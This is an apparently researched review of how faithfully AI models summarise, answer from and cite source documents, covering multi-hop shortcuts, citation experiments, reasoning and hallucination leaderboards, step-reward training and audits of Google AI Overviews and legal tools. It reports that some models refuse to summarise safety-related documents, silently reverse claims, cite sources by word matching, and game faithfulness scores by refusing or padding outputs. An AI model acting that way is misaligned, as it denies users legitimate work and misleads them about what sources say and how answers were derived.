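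The task was summarising rather than answering questions, but the larger difference is probably that many of the documents contain health misinformation or social prejudice, which developers train models not to repeat. On political, moral and unsettled scientific questions, where models don't strongly favour one answer, every model tested was faithful at least 86.6% of the time.

Counting all departures from the document together hides how differently the models behaved. On the safety-related documents, Claude refused to write a summary in 46.6% of cases and silently reversed the claim in 1.3%. A version of Tulu 3 70B, an open model, silently reversed it in 46.9%. Users can see a refusal, but someone who reads a reversed claim believes the document says the opposite of what it does.

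### Questions that need several facts

Some answers need support from more than one sentence. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset, contains many questions that require two or more facts, and people marked the sentences needed for each answer.

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi et al., 2020) gives the example of a question that asks which country gained independence when the Cold War started. One sentence in the source dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another dates India's independence to the same year. The proper derivation finds the year and then looks for the country. But if only one sentence gives a date for a country's independence, a model can pick India without finding out when the Cold War began. The answer is then correct and supported by the source, but the model hasn't combined the two facts.

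The marked sentences catch some of these shortcuts because they let evaluators score the evidence a model names as well as its answer. In *Single Sequence Prediction over Reasoning Graphs for Multi-hop QA* (2023), one of two systems gave more correct answers to questions with four or more supporting facts but was worse at identifying those facts. Even naming the right sentences doesn't prove that the model combined them. It can find a sentence about the start of the Cold War and, separately, one about independence, and return both without ever comparing the dates.

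Trivedi and colleagues therefore split the evidence:

1. Remove the sentence about the Cold War and ask the question.
2. Put it back, remove the sentence about India, and ask again.
3. Keep whichever answer the model was more confident about.

If a model answers correctly when it sees the two necessary facts only separately, it could have answered without combining them. XLNet, a strong model at the time, had a word-overlap score (F1) of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but only 17.5 of those points required combining facts. A much simpler model scored about as many points by combining facts. The 17.5 may be too low, because the test measures what a model could score by using shortcuts, and XLNet may not have used them every time.

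Removing evidence can also make the test stricter. In a second version of the dataset by Trivedi and colleagues, the model gets credit for a question only if it also recognises that the source is insufficient when either fact is missing. Training on this version reduced the score available through shortcuts by 19 points. *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (2019) instead added documents that would mislead a model that only matches words but left the correct answer valid. For the Cold War question, this could be a passage about a country that became independent in 1960. Strong models scored significantly lower with these documents added.

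MuSiQue, a 2022 successor to HotpotQA, links single-fact questions so that each depends on the answer to the one before. This blocks many shortcuts, but a model can still use facts it learned in training, which is a bigger problem with current models than it was with XLNet. For example, a current model has learned when the Cold War began. If it still answers "India" after the experimenter removes the sentence giving that date, it may have taken a shortcut or used the date it learned in training.

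Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, avoided MuSiQue for this reason and instead inserted invented facts into a condensed version of Balzac's novels. They asked 30 questions at a time. Some asked for a stated fact, some needed an inference, often from several facts, and some had no answer in the text. They tested four of the cheaper models from 2025, each with the longest text it could take.

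With ten facts spread evenly through the text, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 90% of the stated facts and got all the inferences right. Claude Haiku 4.5 found 30% and got none of the inferences right. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili read this as a failure to reason with facts that the model can find. A simpler explanation is that Haiku rarely found all the facts an inference needed. If a model finds each fact 30% of the time and an inference needs two, it will have both 9% of the time. With ten such questions, it would get none right about 39% of the time even if its reasoning were perfect. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could repeat each inference question with only the relevant sentences as the source.

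### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Many systems attach citations to their answers, but the cited passage may not be where the answer came from. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the cited passage supports the claim, and faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. In the paper's example, a model has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany, writes that, and then finds a supporting passage. The citation is correct, but the reader can't tell it from one the model relied on.

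Researchers tested whether Command R+, a 2024 model trained to cite sources, used the content of the documents it cited. They first asked it a question, such as who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. It answered "Carl Weathers" and cited the documents that supported this. They then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of another document, such as one about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and asked again. If the model cited that document for the same answer, it had apparently matched the name instead of using the document's content.

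| Document with the added words | Same answer given again | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 525 | 290 (55%) |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this by saying that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which overstates what they measured. The 57% is the share of altered documents that the model cited in one condition, not a share of its normal citations. An altered document about the film is also more ambiguous than one about Nixon, because a passage about Apollo Creed that ends with "Carl Weathers" could look like weak support for the answer. This may partly explain why the figure is so much higher for relevant documents.

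To check this, they gave the model only the altered document. The model produced the original answer in 14% to 21% of cases, so most of these documents probably didn't contain enough to support that answer. But when given only documents it had originally cited, the model produced the answer in just 30% to 43% of cases, so the check is noisy.

The experiment also doesn't directly test the worry behind it, because the citation of the Nixon document is incorrect as well as unused, and an ordinary check of whether the passage supports the claim would catch it. The experiment shows that this model sometimes cites by matching words. That makes it likely that some of its correct citations arise in the same way, but the experiment doesn't measure how many.

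Comparing a model's output with its source can show whether a claim is derivable from the source, but not whether the model derived it from there, which depends on how the model worked. An answer the model remembered can match one it took from the passage word for word, so no detector or judge, however good, can tell them apart by comparing the two texts.

Experiments get closer to testing faithfulness by changing the input. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) asks models such as GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each question with a user's suggestion, then four times without it, since answers can vary by chance. The same method would work with a passage in place of the suggestion. If the answer changes when the passage is removed, the passage probably influenced it.

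An answer that stays the same when the passage is removed is harder to interpret. Suppose a passage states that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the model also answers "Berlin" without it. The model may still have relied on the passage when it had one. Changing "Berlin" to "Bonn" in the passage is more informative, because the passage then conflicts with the model's memory. But if the model answers "Bonn", this shows only that it can follow the passage over its memory, not that it relied on the passage in the original case, where both gave the same answer.

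Support from the source matters most to most readers, because they can check it and act on it. People deciding whether to trust a system with documents that will change have more reason to care whether the model used the source. For example, if a company's refund policy matches what the model already knows, the model may give correct, well-cited answers for months, then keep describing the old policy after the company changes it.

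### When refusing looks like faithfulness

A model that declines every question is right whenever the source has no answer. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili found a case close to this in their experiment with Balzac, which used two prompts. The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that the text clearly supported. The strict prompt also told the model to reply "not mentioned" if the text had no answer, and not to make anything up.

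The table shows GPT-5 mini's results with the longest text it could take. Each percentage in the three middle columns is based on ten questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the average of the scores on answerable and unanswerable questions, so a model that always refuses to answer gets 50%.

| Where the facts were | Prompt | Stated facts | Inferences | No answer in text | Balanced score |
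|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | Standard | 100% | 90% | 40% | 67.5% |
| Spread evenly | Strict | 70% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Clustered around the middle | Standard | 60% | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Clustered around the middle | Strict | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Tightly clustered in the middle | Either | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili use "faithfulness" to mean a model's score on unanswerable questions. The model they tested scored highest on this measure where it was useless, a problem they call "Faithfulness Masking." They advise reading the score together with the share of facts found.

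They attribute much of the refusing to the strict prompt, which seems right for the facts clustered around the middle. It doesn't explain the last row, where the model found nothing with the standard prompt either. When the facts were spread evenly, the strict prompt improved results overall, but partly because the standard prompt has no instruction allowing the model to decline. A model can become more cautious without losing much accuracy on stated facts. Averaged over all text lengths and positions, the strict prompt raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score on unanswerable questions from 86.7% to 91.2% and lowered its score on stated facts only from 99.4% to 98.7%.

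*FaithEval* has the same problem. A program that always printed "unknown" would get 100% on the unanswerable task, and one that always printed "conflict" would get 100% on the inconsistent task. The results are therefore meaningful only alongside the scores on ordinary passages. When Ming and colleagues added the instruction about conflicts to questions with ordinary, consistent passages, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 85%, and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%.

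A test of question answering needs at least three figures: the share of answerable questions the model gets right, the share of unanswerable ones it declines, and the share of its answers that the source supports. Exact match can measure the first if the answers are short and the experimenter has ruled out that the model is answering from memory. The third needs the claim-checking methods used for summaries, especially when answers are several sentences long.

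Even these figures miss a useful kind of answer, one that reports what the source says and adds that it looks wrong. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) accounts for such answers when grading responses based on search results with a planted error. The judge records which value the answer commits to and, separately, whether the answer warns the user about the results. "According to the search results" doesn't count as a warning. A model that repeats the planted value with a clear warning therefore gets a different grade from one that repeats it without comment, although exact match would treat both answers as the same.

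## Whether more reasoning makes outputs more faithful

A model that writes out its reasoning can combine facts from different parts of a source and check a draft against it, but it can also add information that the source doesn't contain. The cleanest way to find out which effect is larger is to change only how much a given model reasons, a setting that many reasoning models offer.

### Turning the reasoning up and down

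Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 summarise how-to guides, scientific papers and tables of results, 100 of each, at settings from minimal to high reasoning. As reasoning increased, faithfulness fell on both automatic scores they used, steeply on AlignScore and mildly on SummaC. The summaries' similarity to human-written ones hardly changed.

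They ran a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, limiting how many tokens it could use for reasoning. The scores below are out of 100.

| Documents | Scorer | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | AlignScore | 49.2 | 61.6 | 52.8 |
| News | SummaC | 32.2 | 32.8 | 31.8 |
| Scientific papers | AlignScore | 87.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
| Scientific papers | SummaC | 48.3 | 47.6 | 53.2 |
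| Tables of results | AlignScore | 98.9 | 99.4 | 98.7 |
| Tables of results | SummaC | 30.7 | 29.4 | 29.6 |

With Gemini, a little reasoning raised AlignScore for all three kinds of document, and more reasoning lowered it again. For the scientific papers, the largest reasoning budget produced the lowest AlignScore but the highest SummaC score, so whether the summaries got better or worse depends on which scorer is used.

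A lower score doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because both scorers can penalise a valid sentence that combines distant facts. If GPT-5 combines more facts when it reasons for longer, its scores could fall without any loss of faithfulness. Human ratings of the summaries from each setting would have settled this, but Yuan and Zhang didn't collect any.

Two PhD students rated five systems from 1 to 5. GPT-5, run at its medium setting, got the highest rating for faithfulness, 4.42. The other four systems all used GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before it answers, and the lowest of them got 3.98. GPT-5 is also the newer model, so its lead may have nothing to do with reasoning.

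Prompting GPT-4.1 to reason didn't help. Its summaries averaged 72.2 on AlignScore after a plain request, and between 60.0 and 67.3 with eight reasoning prompts. For one of these prompts, the published scores are identical with and without worked examples, so at least one set must be wrong. Another prompt has the model summarise a document in chunks and then merge the results. One source, a guide to cutting vegetables, recommends pieces of 2–3 inches for cooking but allows longer ones for eating raw. The merged summary wrongly applies the 2–3 inch limit to raw vegetables too, probably because the model lost the condition when it worked in chunks.

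*HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) avoids unreliable scorers by using settings where a program can check the answers. The model reads a description of a grid of rooms, a chess game or a computer terminal log, then answers questions about it. Perceptual questions are mostly about something the description shows, such as the colour of a ball. Causal questions are usually about what would happen after an action or event, such as which floor tiles a flood will have covered a few steps later.

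In the grid, enabling thinking in Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut its perceptual errors from 2.8% to 1.1% but raised its causal errors from 19.7% to 24.0%. At the highest thinking setting, causal errors reached 27.1% and perceptual errors rose back to 2.5%. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives a model more opportunities to invent intermediate states.

The other two settings don't support this as a general rule. The table compares error rates with thinking off and at the medium level.

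| Setting | Model | All errors | Causal errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | Sonnet 4.6 | 7.2% → 7.7% | 19.7% → 24.0% |
| Grid | GPT-5.5 | 4.8% → 5.0% | 24.5% → 25.3% |
| Chess | Sonnet 4.6 | 39.7% → 19.8% | 49.0% → 44.0% |
| Chess | GPT-5.5 | 48.3% → 0.3% | 43.0% → 1.0% |
| Terminal | Sonnet 4.6 | 20.8% → 17.8% | 10.4% → 9.4% |
| Terminal | GPT-5.5 | 13.6% → 5.9% | 6.6% → 0.9% |

Some of the grid's causal questions may have no answer that a model can derive. Two levels have the same layout, but in one a gate stays open once opened, and in the other it can lock again. In some versions no notice states the rule, so the model has to infer it from what it has seen. If the description doesn't determine which rule applies, the model can't derive it by reasoning more.

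Most summaries report what a source says and don't predict what happens next, so the perceptual results matter more here. They are encouraging for long sources, because thinking cut GPT-5.5's perceptual errors from 18.1% to 1.0% on terminal logs that run to tens of thousands of characters. Thinking helped less with recognising that a log doesn't determine the answer to a question. GPT-5.5 handled 80.8% of such questions correctly without thinking, 76.9% at the medium thinking level and 84.3% at the high level.

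### Vectara's leaderboard

Much of the belief that reasoning makes summaries less faithful comes from a public leaderboard run by Vectara. The company has each model summarise more than 7,700 articles, from news stories to technical manuals, and scores the summaries with the commercial version of its detector, HHEM. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM flags, excluding articles the model declined to summarise. Vectara sells this detector and recommends it at the end of the leaderboard's announcement, so the company benefits from high rates, though it has no obvious reason to want reasoning models in particular to do badly.

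In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

The most recent figures are from May 2026, the date DEV.co's *hallucination leaderboard* gives for its last update. The copy in CodingFleet's *ai model hallucination rates 2026* (2026) lists hallucination rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 10.8% for Kimi K2.6, 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 9.8% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The newest models are missing from this table.

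These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, training and summary length. Longer summaries have more sentences that could fail, but length is unlikely to explain the whole gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Flash-Lite. If every sentence were equally likely to fail, Gemini 3 Pro's summaries would have to be more than four times as long as Flash-Lite's to account for it.

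The prompt further complicates the results because it restricts models to the passage and includes the instructions "Do not infer. Do not use your internal knowledge." Under those instructions, a model summarizing the drug trial couldn't even state that 90 people got the placebo. A model that did so would have disobeyed the prompt without misreading the passage.

HHEM doesn't apply the rule as written, because it isn't given the prompt. It may pass a plain deduction and flag a looser one. A rate of 13.6% could therefore reflect misreadings, outside facts, sensible inferences and mistakes by the detector. Vectara hasn't published a breakdown for these articles, and outsiders can't make one because the articles are private.

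### What DeepSeek-R1 added

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and Vectara compared it with DeepSeek's non-reasoning model, V3. On the older set of about 1,000 articles used for Vectara's leaderboard, R1 had a hallucination rate of 14.3% and V3 had 3.9%.

Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* also reports results from using pairs of LLM judges to score the summaries instead. It includes a second comparison, between OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and its ordinary model GPT-4o.

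| Scorer | R1 | V3 | o1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1 | 14.3% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.4% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1% | 2.0% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.9% | 2.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

The gap between R1 and V3 shrinks from more than 10 points to just over 1, and the order of o1 and GPT-4o reverses. Those two models differ by about five summaries in a thousand according to the judges and nine according to HHEM, so either difference could be due to chance.

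To find out what HHEM was flagging, Vectara randomly sampled 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged the summary by one DeepSeek model, R1 or V3, and passed the other's. Five people then read both summaries of each article. Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* reports that they found unsupported content in 46 of R1's summaries and 19 of V3's. They labeled 33 of the R1 cases and 7 of the V3 cases "benign", FaithBench's term for additions that a reader would accept, which left 13 more serious cases for R1 and 12 for V3.

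Vectara warns that choosing articles this way may exaggerate how much of R1's unsupported content is benign. But the sample is good for explaining why R1's rate is higher, because articles on which both models got the same verdict add equally to both rates. In the 50 pairs, R1 had 27 more summaries with unsupported content than V3, and benign additions account for 26 of them. With so few pairs, R1 could still make serious errors somewhat more often than V3, but misreading seems to explain little of the difference.

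The published examples show what R1 was adding.

| Source | R1's addition | What a derivation would need |
|---|---|---|
| Names the show *Weekly Idol* and its hosts | The show is South Korean | The fact itself |
| Names the 2011 film *Rio* and its sequel | The film is animated | The fact itself |
| Police found plants in "an elaborate grow house" and arrested a man | The plants were cannabis | A plausible inference from the grow house and the arrest |
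| A disease had over 150,000 cases in around 150 countries by 14 March | The disease was COVID-19 | Knowledge of the pandemic, matched to the date and numbers |

"South Korean" and "animated" can't be derived from the source even if common knowledge is allowed, because the source gives only a name. "Cannabis" can be derived if plausible inference is allowed, and "COVID-19" can be derived by readers who remember 2020. So some of what HHEM flags is reasonable inference, but four examples are too few to estimate how much.

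R1's additions were mostly harmless here, probably because the articles covered well-known subjects. Such additions are more dangerous when the source is a private contract or describes an obscure company, because they are more likely to be wrong and the reader can't easily spot the errors. HHEM's strictness is therefore defensible, even if the word "hallucination" makes these additions sound worse than they are.

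Reasoning doesn't seem to have caused them. Vectara gave V3 the reasoning that R1 had written about each article and asked V3 for a summary. V3's rate was then 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%. When the prompt just told V3 to think step by step, the rate was 1.5%. If R1's reasoning had been full of misreadings or outside facts, V3 would probably have repeated some of them. It is more likely that R1's training taught it to add helpful details as it writes, though Vectara could only speculate about this.

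The LLM judges measured a smaller gap partly because they accepted additions that were true but not in the source. Human annotators found something unsupported in 46 of R1's 50 summaries, so a detector that flagged every summary would have agreed with them 92% of the time, and one that passed every summary would have agreed 8% of the time. A judge with a simple prompt agreed 14% of the time. HHEM agreed 88% of the time, which Vectara presents as a reason to use it, although flagging every summary would have scored higher. V3's summaries are a fairer test. On those, HHEM agreed with the annotators 70% of the time and the simple judge 63%.

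FaithJudge, the judge that sees human-annotated examples, finds lower hallucination rates in several reasoning models than in ordinary ones. Tamber and colleagues used it for a second Vectara leaderboard, which covers question answering and descriptions of data as well as summaries. On the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro has a hallucination rate of 6.65% and a later version of R1 has 9.78%, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 15.85% for GPT-4o. The tasks and some of the models differ from those in the earlier comparison, so the change of scorer may not fully explain the new order. But FaithJudge often accepts benign additions, which would favour a model whose additions are usually true.

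Added background knowledge is the best-supported explanation for R1's higher rate, and the apparent size of the gap depends on how strictly the scorer treats such additions. There is much less evidence for the newer models on the leaderboard. The closest comes from the Gray Zone study, in which more of GPT-5's sentences were ambiguous or dependent on outside knowledge than were clearly unfaithful. A similar mixture could explain GPT-5's rate on the leaderboard, but nobody has published the human labels that would show this.

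### Rewarding steps that the source supports

Developers usually train reasoning models by rewarding correct final answers, so a model can earn the full reward for a correct answer even if its reasoning misreads the source. Two research groups have tried rewarding the reasoning steps as well, and both named their method FaithRL. Each group tested its method on answering questions from supplied passages, not on summarization.

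*Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) first measured how often small reasoning models make unsupported statements. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answered questions about news articles. The articles supported 67.4% of its answers, but only 6% of its reasoning traces were free of unsupported sentences. That share was still only 39.1% when counting just the sentences that mattered most to the answer.

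The 6% figure makes the traces look worse than they are, because a single unsupported sentence fails a whole trace. In traces that led to a correct answer, 21% of sentences were unsupported, compared with 41% in traces that led to a wrong answer. Some of these sentences may be readings that the model later rejected, but a judge that sees one sentence at a time can't tell. Still, correct answers often come with unsupported steps, as they did in the older puzzle-solving systems.

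The method of Nie and colleagues assigns rewards as follows:

1. If the final answer is wrong, everything the model wrote gets −1.
2. If the answer is right, it gets +1, and HHEM compares each sentence of the trace with the passage. A supported sentence gets +1 and an unsupported one gets −1.
3. Sentences that repeat earlier ones lose part of their reward. Without this penalty, the model learns to pile up supported sentences that add nothing.
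4. Where HHEM finds an unsupported sentence, the program cuts the trace just before it and has the model continue again from there. Training then compares the two continuations, which share the same beginning.

The table compares this method with no further training, a standard reward for correct answers only (GRPO), and FSPO, an earlier method that also scores steps. The figures are averages over five question-answering datasets. Accuracy is word overlap with the correct answer, and a separate language model judged whether the passage supported each answer.

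| Model | Training | Supported answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Answer reward only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | Step rewards | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 90.1% | 69.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Answer reward only | 81.8% | 69.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | FSPO | 90.2% | 69.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Step rewards | 91.5% | 73.7 |

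Step rewards raised accuracy more than they raised the share of supported answers. For Qwen3, which was already mostly faithful, that share rose by just over one point. The answer-only baseline may also be weak, since it lowered the distilled model's accuracy despite rewarding only correct answers.

The traces improved more clearly. In the distilled model's traces with correct answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 21% to 7.5%. Training this model on answers alone made its answers better supported but its traces less well supported.

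Nie and colleagues also argue that a bad step does harm even if the answer is right. They had GPT-5.2 write five new questions designed to trigger each misreading again, and kept the one that the model got wrong most often. The distilled model gave unfaithful answers to 59% of these questions and Qwen3 to 49%. This shows that someone can exploit a misreading, but it is weak evidence of how often the misreading would cause errors in normal use, because each question was chosen as the worst of five.

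Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, combine step rewards with an incentive to decline when the passages lack the answer. Their reward depends on how the model did before training. If it was correct in a share x₀ of cases and wrong in a share y₀ (unnecessary refusals make up the rest), then

- a correct answer, or a correct refusal, earns +y₀
- refusing a question that the passages do answer earns 0
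- a wrong answer costs x₀

On one of the test sets, Qwen2.5 7B started with x₀ = 0.592 and y₀ = 0.163. With those values, attempting an answerable question is worthwhile only if the model is at least 78% likely to be right, because 0.592 ÷ (0.592 + 0.163) = 0.784. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else would make guessing worthwhile however unlikely the guess was to be right.

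The method then adjusts the credit for each step. If a response scored above average for its question, the method reinforces only the supported steps. If the response scored below average, the method penalises only the unsupported steps, so the model keeps the supported steps of a failed attempt. "Supported" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere, because a step may use only the evidence that the question needs. A step that accurately reports an irrelevant sentence from the source therefore counts as unfaithful.

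The results below are averages over three datasets whose questions take several facts to answer. Some questions could not be answered from the passages, usually because the researchers had removed one of the necessary documents. TruthRL, the strongest of the earlier methods they tested, rewards only final responses but encourages the model to refuse when it is unsure.

| Model | Training | Correct | Wrong |
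|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 62.3% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Answer reward only | 80.7% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 67.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Answer reward only | 82.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | TruthRL | 82.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% |

During FaithRL training, the share of supported steps in Qwen's traces rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, while the answer-only reward and TruthRL produced no meaningful increase. Some rise was to be expected, because FaithRL rewards supported steps. Results on school mathematics problems that weren't part of the training are better evidence. Among correct solutions, 68.3% of steps matched the reference solution after FaithRL, compared with 52.3% after the answer-only reward.

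Most of the drop in wrong answers came from the new answer reward. When Gui and colleagues added only that reward to ordinary training, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 14.4% to 8.8%, but its correct answers also fell, from 82.8% to 79.8%. Adding step rewards as well reduced wrong answers to 7.3% and brought correct answers back up to 82.4%. The step rewards mainly let the model become more cautious with almost no loss of correct answers.

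Either method would be difficult to apply to summaries. Gui and colleagues need a list of the evidence that each question requires, and a summary has no such list. Nie and colleagues' method is easier to transfer because it needs only the source and a detector, but the model learns the detector's standard, including its mistakes. If HHEM rejects a valid deduction, training will discourage it just as it discourages a misreading. Accuracy rose in their experiments, so this did no obvious damage to short answers. In a summary, however, the model could keep its reward high by copying sentences and drawing no conclusions from them.

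## Audits of search, news and legal tools in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the source text. In an audit, they ask a real product questions and check its answers against the pages it cites. They usually can't see what text the model received, so they have to treat the cited pages as the source.

### Tracing AI Overviews back to the pages they cite

Google's AI Overviews are short answers, written by a Gemini model, that appear above the search results with links to supporting pages. More than two billion people see them. Google has said they generally don't hallucinate the way other language model products might.

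To test this, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches that were trending in the United States between 13 March and 21 April 2026. About half were about sport. An overview appeared for 7,583 of them (13.7%), and much more often when the search was phrased as a question (64.7%). They then checked the overviews in four steps:

1. A program saved each overview and its links, using a fresh browser for every search.
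2. The program downloaded the text of the linked pages, except those on social media.
3. Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, a language model from xAI, split each overview into claims that make sense on their own.
4. The same model compared each claim with the full text of every page the overview cited, and chose one of five verdicts.

This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews.

| Verdict | Share | Claim | What the cited pages contain |
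|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for *Sinners* | The same statement |
| Supported loosely or by inference | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars are scheduled to end around 10:30 pm | The 2025 finishing time and a typical length of three and a half hours |
| Cited pages conflict | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film | One page has 2023, another 2024 |
| Contradicted | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon | It loops around the Moon without entering orbit |
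| Absent | 7.0% | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | Other ticket sellers, but not AXS |

Xu and colleagues count the last three groups as unsupported, which gives their headline rate of 11.0%. The boundaries are debatable. The date of *Good Grief* can be derived from one of the cited pages, though a better answer would mention the conflict. They accept the Oscars claim, but the pages only make 10:30 likely and don't show that it was scheduled. Counting only contradicted and absent claims gives 9.6%, and counting everything that isn't clearly supported gives 15.4%.

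The Artemis II claim looks like a misreading. The overview gets the mission and destination right but wrongly says the spacecraft orbits the Moon, which a cited page explicitly rules out. The model may also have relied on a general memory that spacecraft sent to the Moon orbit it. Someone who reads only the overview has no way to notice the error.

Only 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews had support for every claim. The other 58% were unfaithful when judged as a whole, though most of these failures were partial. The median overview had support for 93% of its claims, and 2.7% of overviews had support for fewer than half.

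### How firm the 11% is

Two annotators checked how the model split 100 overviews into claims. Only 24 of the 1,379 claims were faulty, but the model missed 273 facts, so it found 83% of the facts. In one published example, an overview lists four channels that will show the American football draft, and the model extracted a claim for every channel except ESPN. The missed facts probably don't distort the result much. Even if they were unsupported twice as often as the others, the overall unsupported rate would rise only to about 13%.

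Annotators agreed with 98 of 100 verdicts, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the sample had just 20 verdicts of each type. One of the 20 "clearly supported" verdicts was too generous, which scales up to about 4% of all claims. If those claims had no support at all, the unsupported rate would be about 15%. The annotators also worked from the references that the model had matched to each claim, so they could have missed support on a page that the model had failed to match.

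Leaving out social media, by contrast, raises the unsupported rate. Sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit supplied 14.2% of the links, and a claim that seems to be absent may come from one of them. Of the contradicted and absent claims, 60% were in overviews with at least one such link. Xu and colleagues calculate that if the unread pages supported all of these, the unsupported rate would fall to about 5.3%. That figure is too low by their own definitions, because a claim that one page contradicts and a video supports would move to the "cited pages conflict" group, which still counts as unsupported. If the unread pages support only the absent claims among these, the rate falls to 6.7%.

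Web pages also change. In the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, only 48% of claims had support. Google takes temperatures and forecasts from its own data feed, and the weather pages had often changed by the time the program downloaded them. An overview may therefore have been right when Google showed it. But fewer than 2% of the overviews were in this category, so weather explains little of the 11%.

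### A stricter match on health questions

Health had the highest support of any topic, 94.8%, though from only 74 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) reports far less support in a test of the same product on health questions five months later. The test used 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI collection with marking criteria written by physicians for each question. An overview appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

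Their checker was HallOumi, an open detector, and the unit was a statement, meaning one paragraph or bullet point. Of 24,060 statements, HallOumi could check 12,175 against a cited page and found support for 47.1%. People who checked 100 statements were more lenient: they accepted 67, and HallOumi accepted 54. HallOumi passed 76.1% of the statements that people accepted and rejected 90.9% of those that people rejected, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected its result:

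(0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) = 0.567

Support was 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 69%. In one failed case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview's advice was to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The unsupported share, 43%, is about four times what Xu and colleagues found. Agnoli and colleagues suggest the gap arose because their questions were harder and their checker was different. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of it, because HallOumi's uncorrected supported share was still only 49.9% on short, single questions and 52.2% on the questions with the fewest marking criteria.

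The rule for matching statements to sources may matter more. HallOumi compared each statement only with the pages cited for that statement, while Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited in the overview. A correct fact next to the wrong link would therefore fail HallOumi's check but pass theirs if another cited page supported it. HallOumi also read long pages in windows of 1,600 tokens, so it couldn't combine distant passages. However, it passed a statement if half of its factual sentences passed, which is lenient. Running both methods on the same overviews would show how much of the gap comes from the method.

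Another 4,996 factual statements had no citation. Counting them as unsupported would lower the corrected share of supported statements from 57% to about 40%, although pages cited elsewhere in the overview may support some of them.

An overview's share of supported statements had almost no correlation (0.01) with its score for accuracy and completeness on the physicians' criteria. Overviews without any citations scored about as well as the rest. Gemini may be answering largely from memory and finding links afterwards, which is the concern behind the experiments on whether models use what they cite. But HallOumi matched human judgments only 81% of the time, and another model, GPT-4.1, graded the answers. Errors in either measure push a correlation towards zero, so the low correlation is weak evidence that the sources had no influence.

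### Real cases cited for the wrong point

A citation that doesn't support its claim is especially serious in law, where an argument depends on the authority behind it. LexisNexis, a legal publisher, had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations from its AI research tool. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested that tool and two from its competitor Thomson Reuters. They preregistered the study, committing to the design before collecting results. They found that each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 did as a general chatbot.

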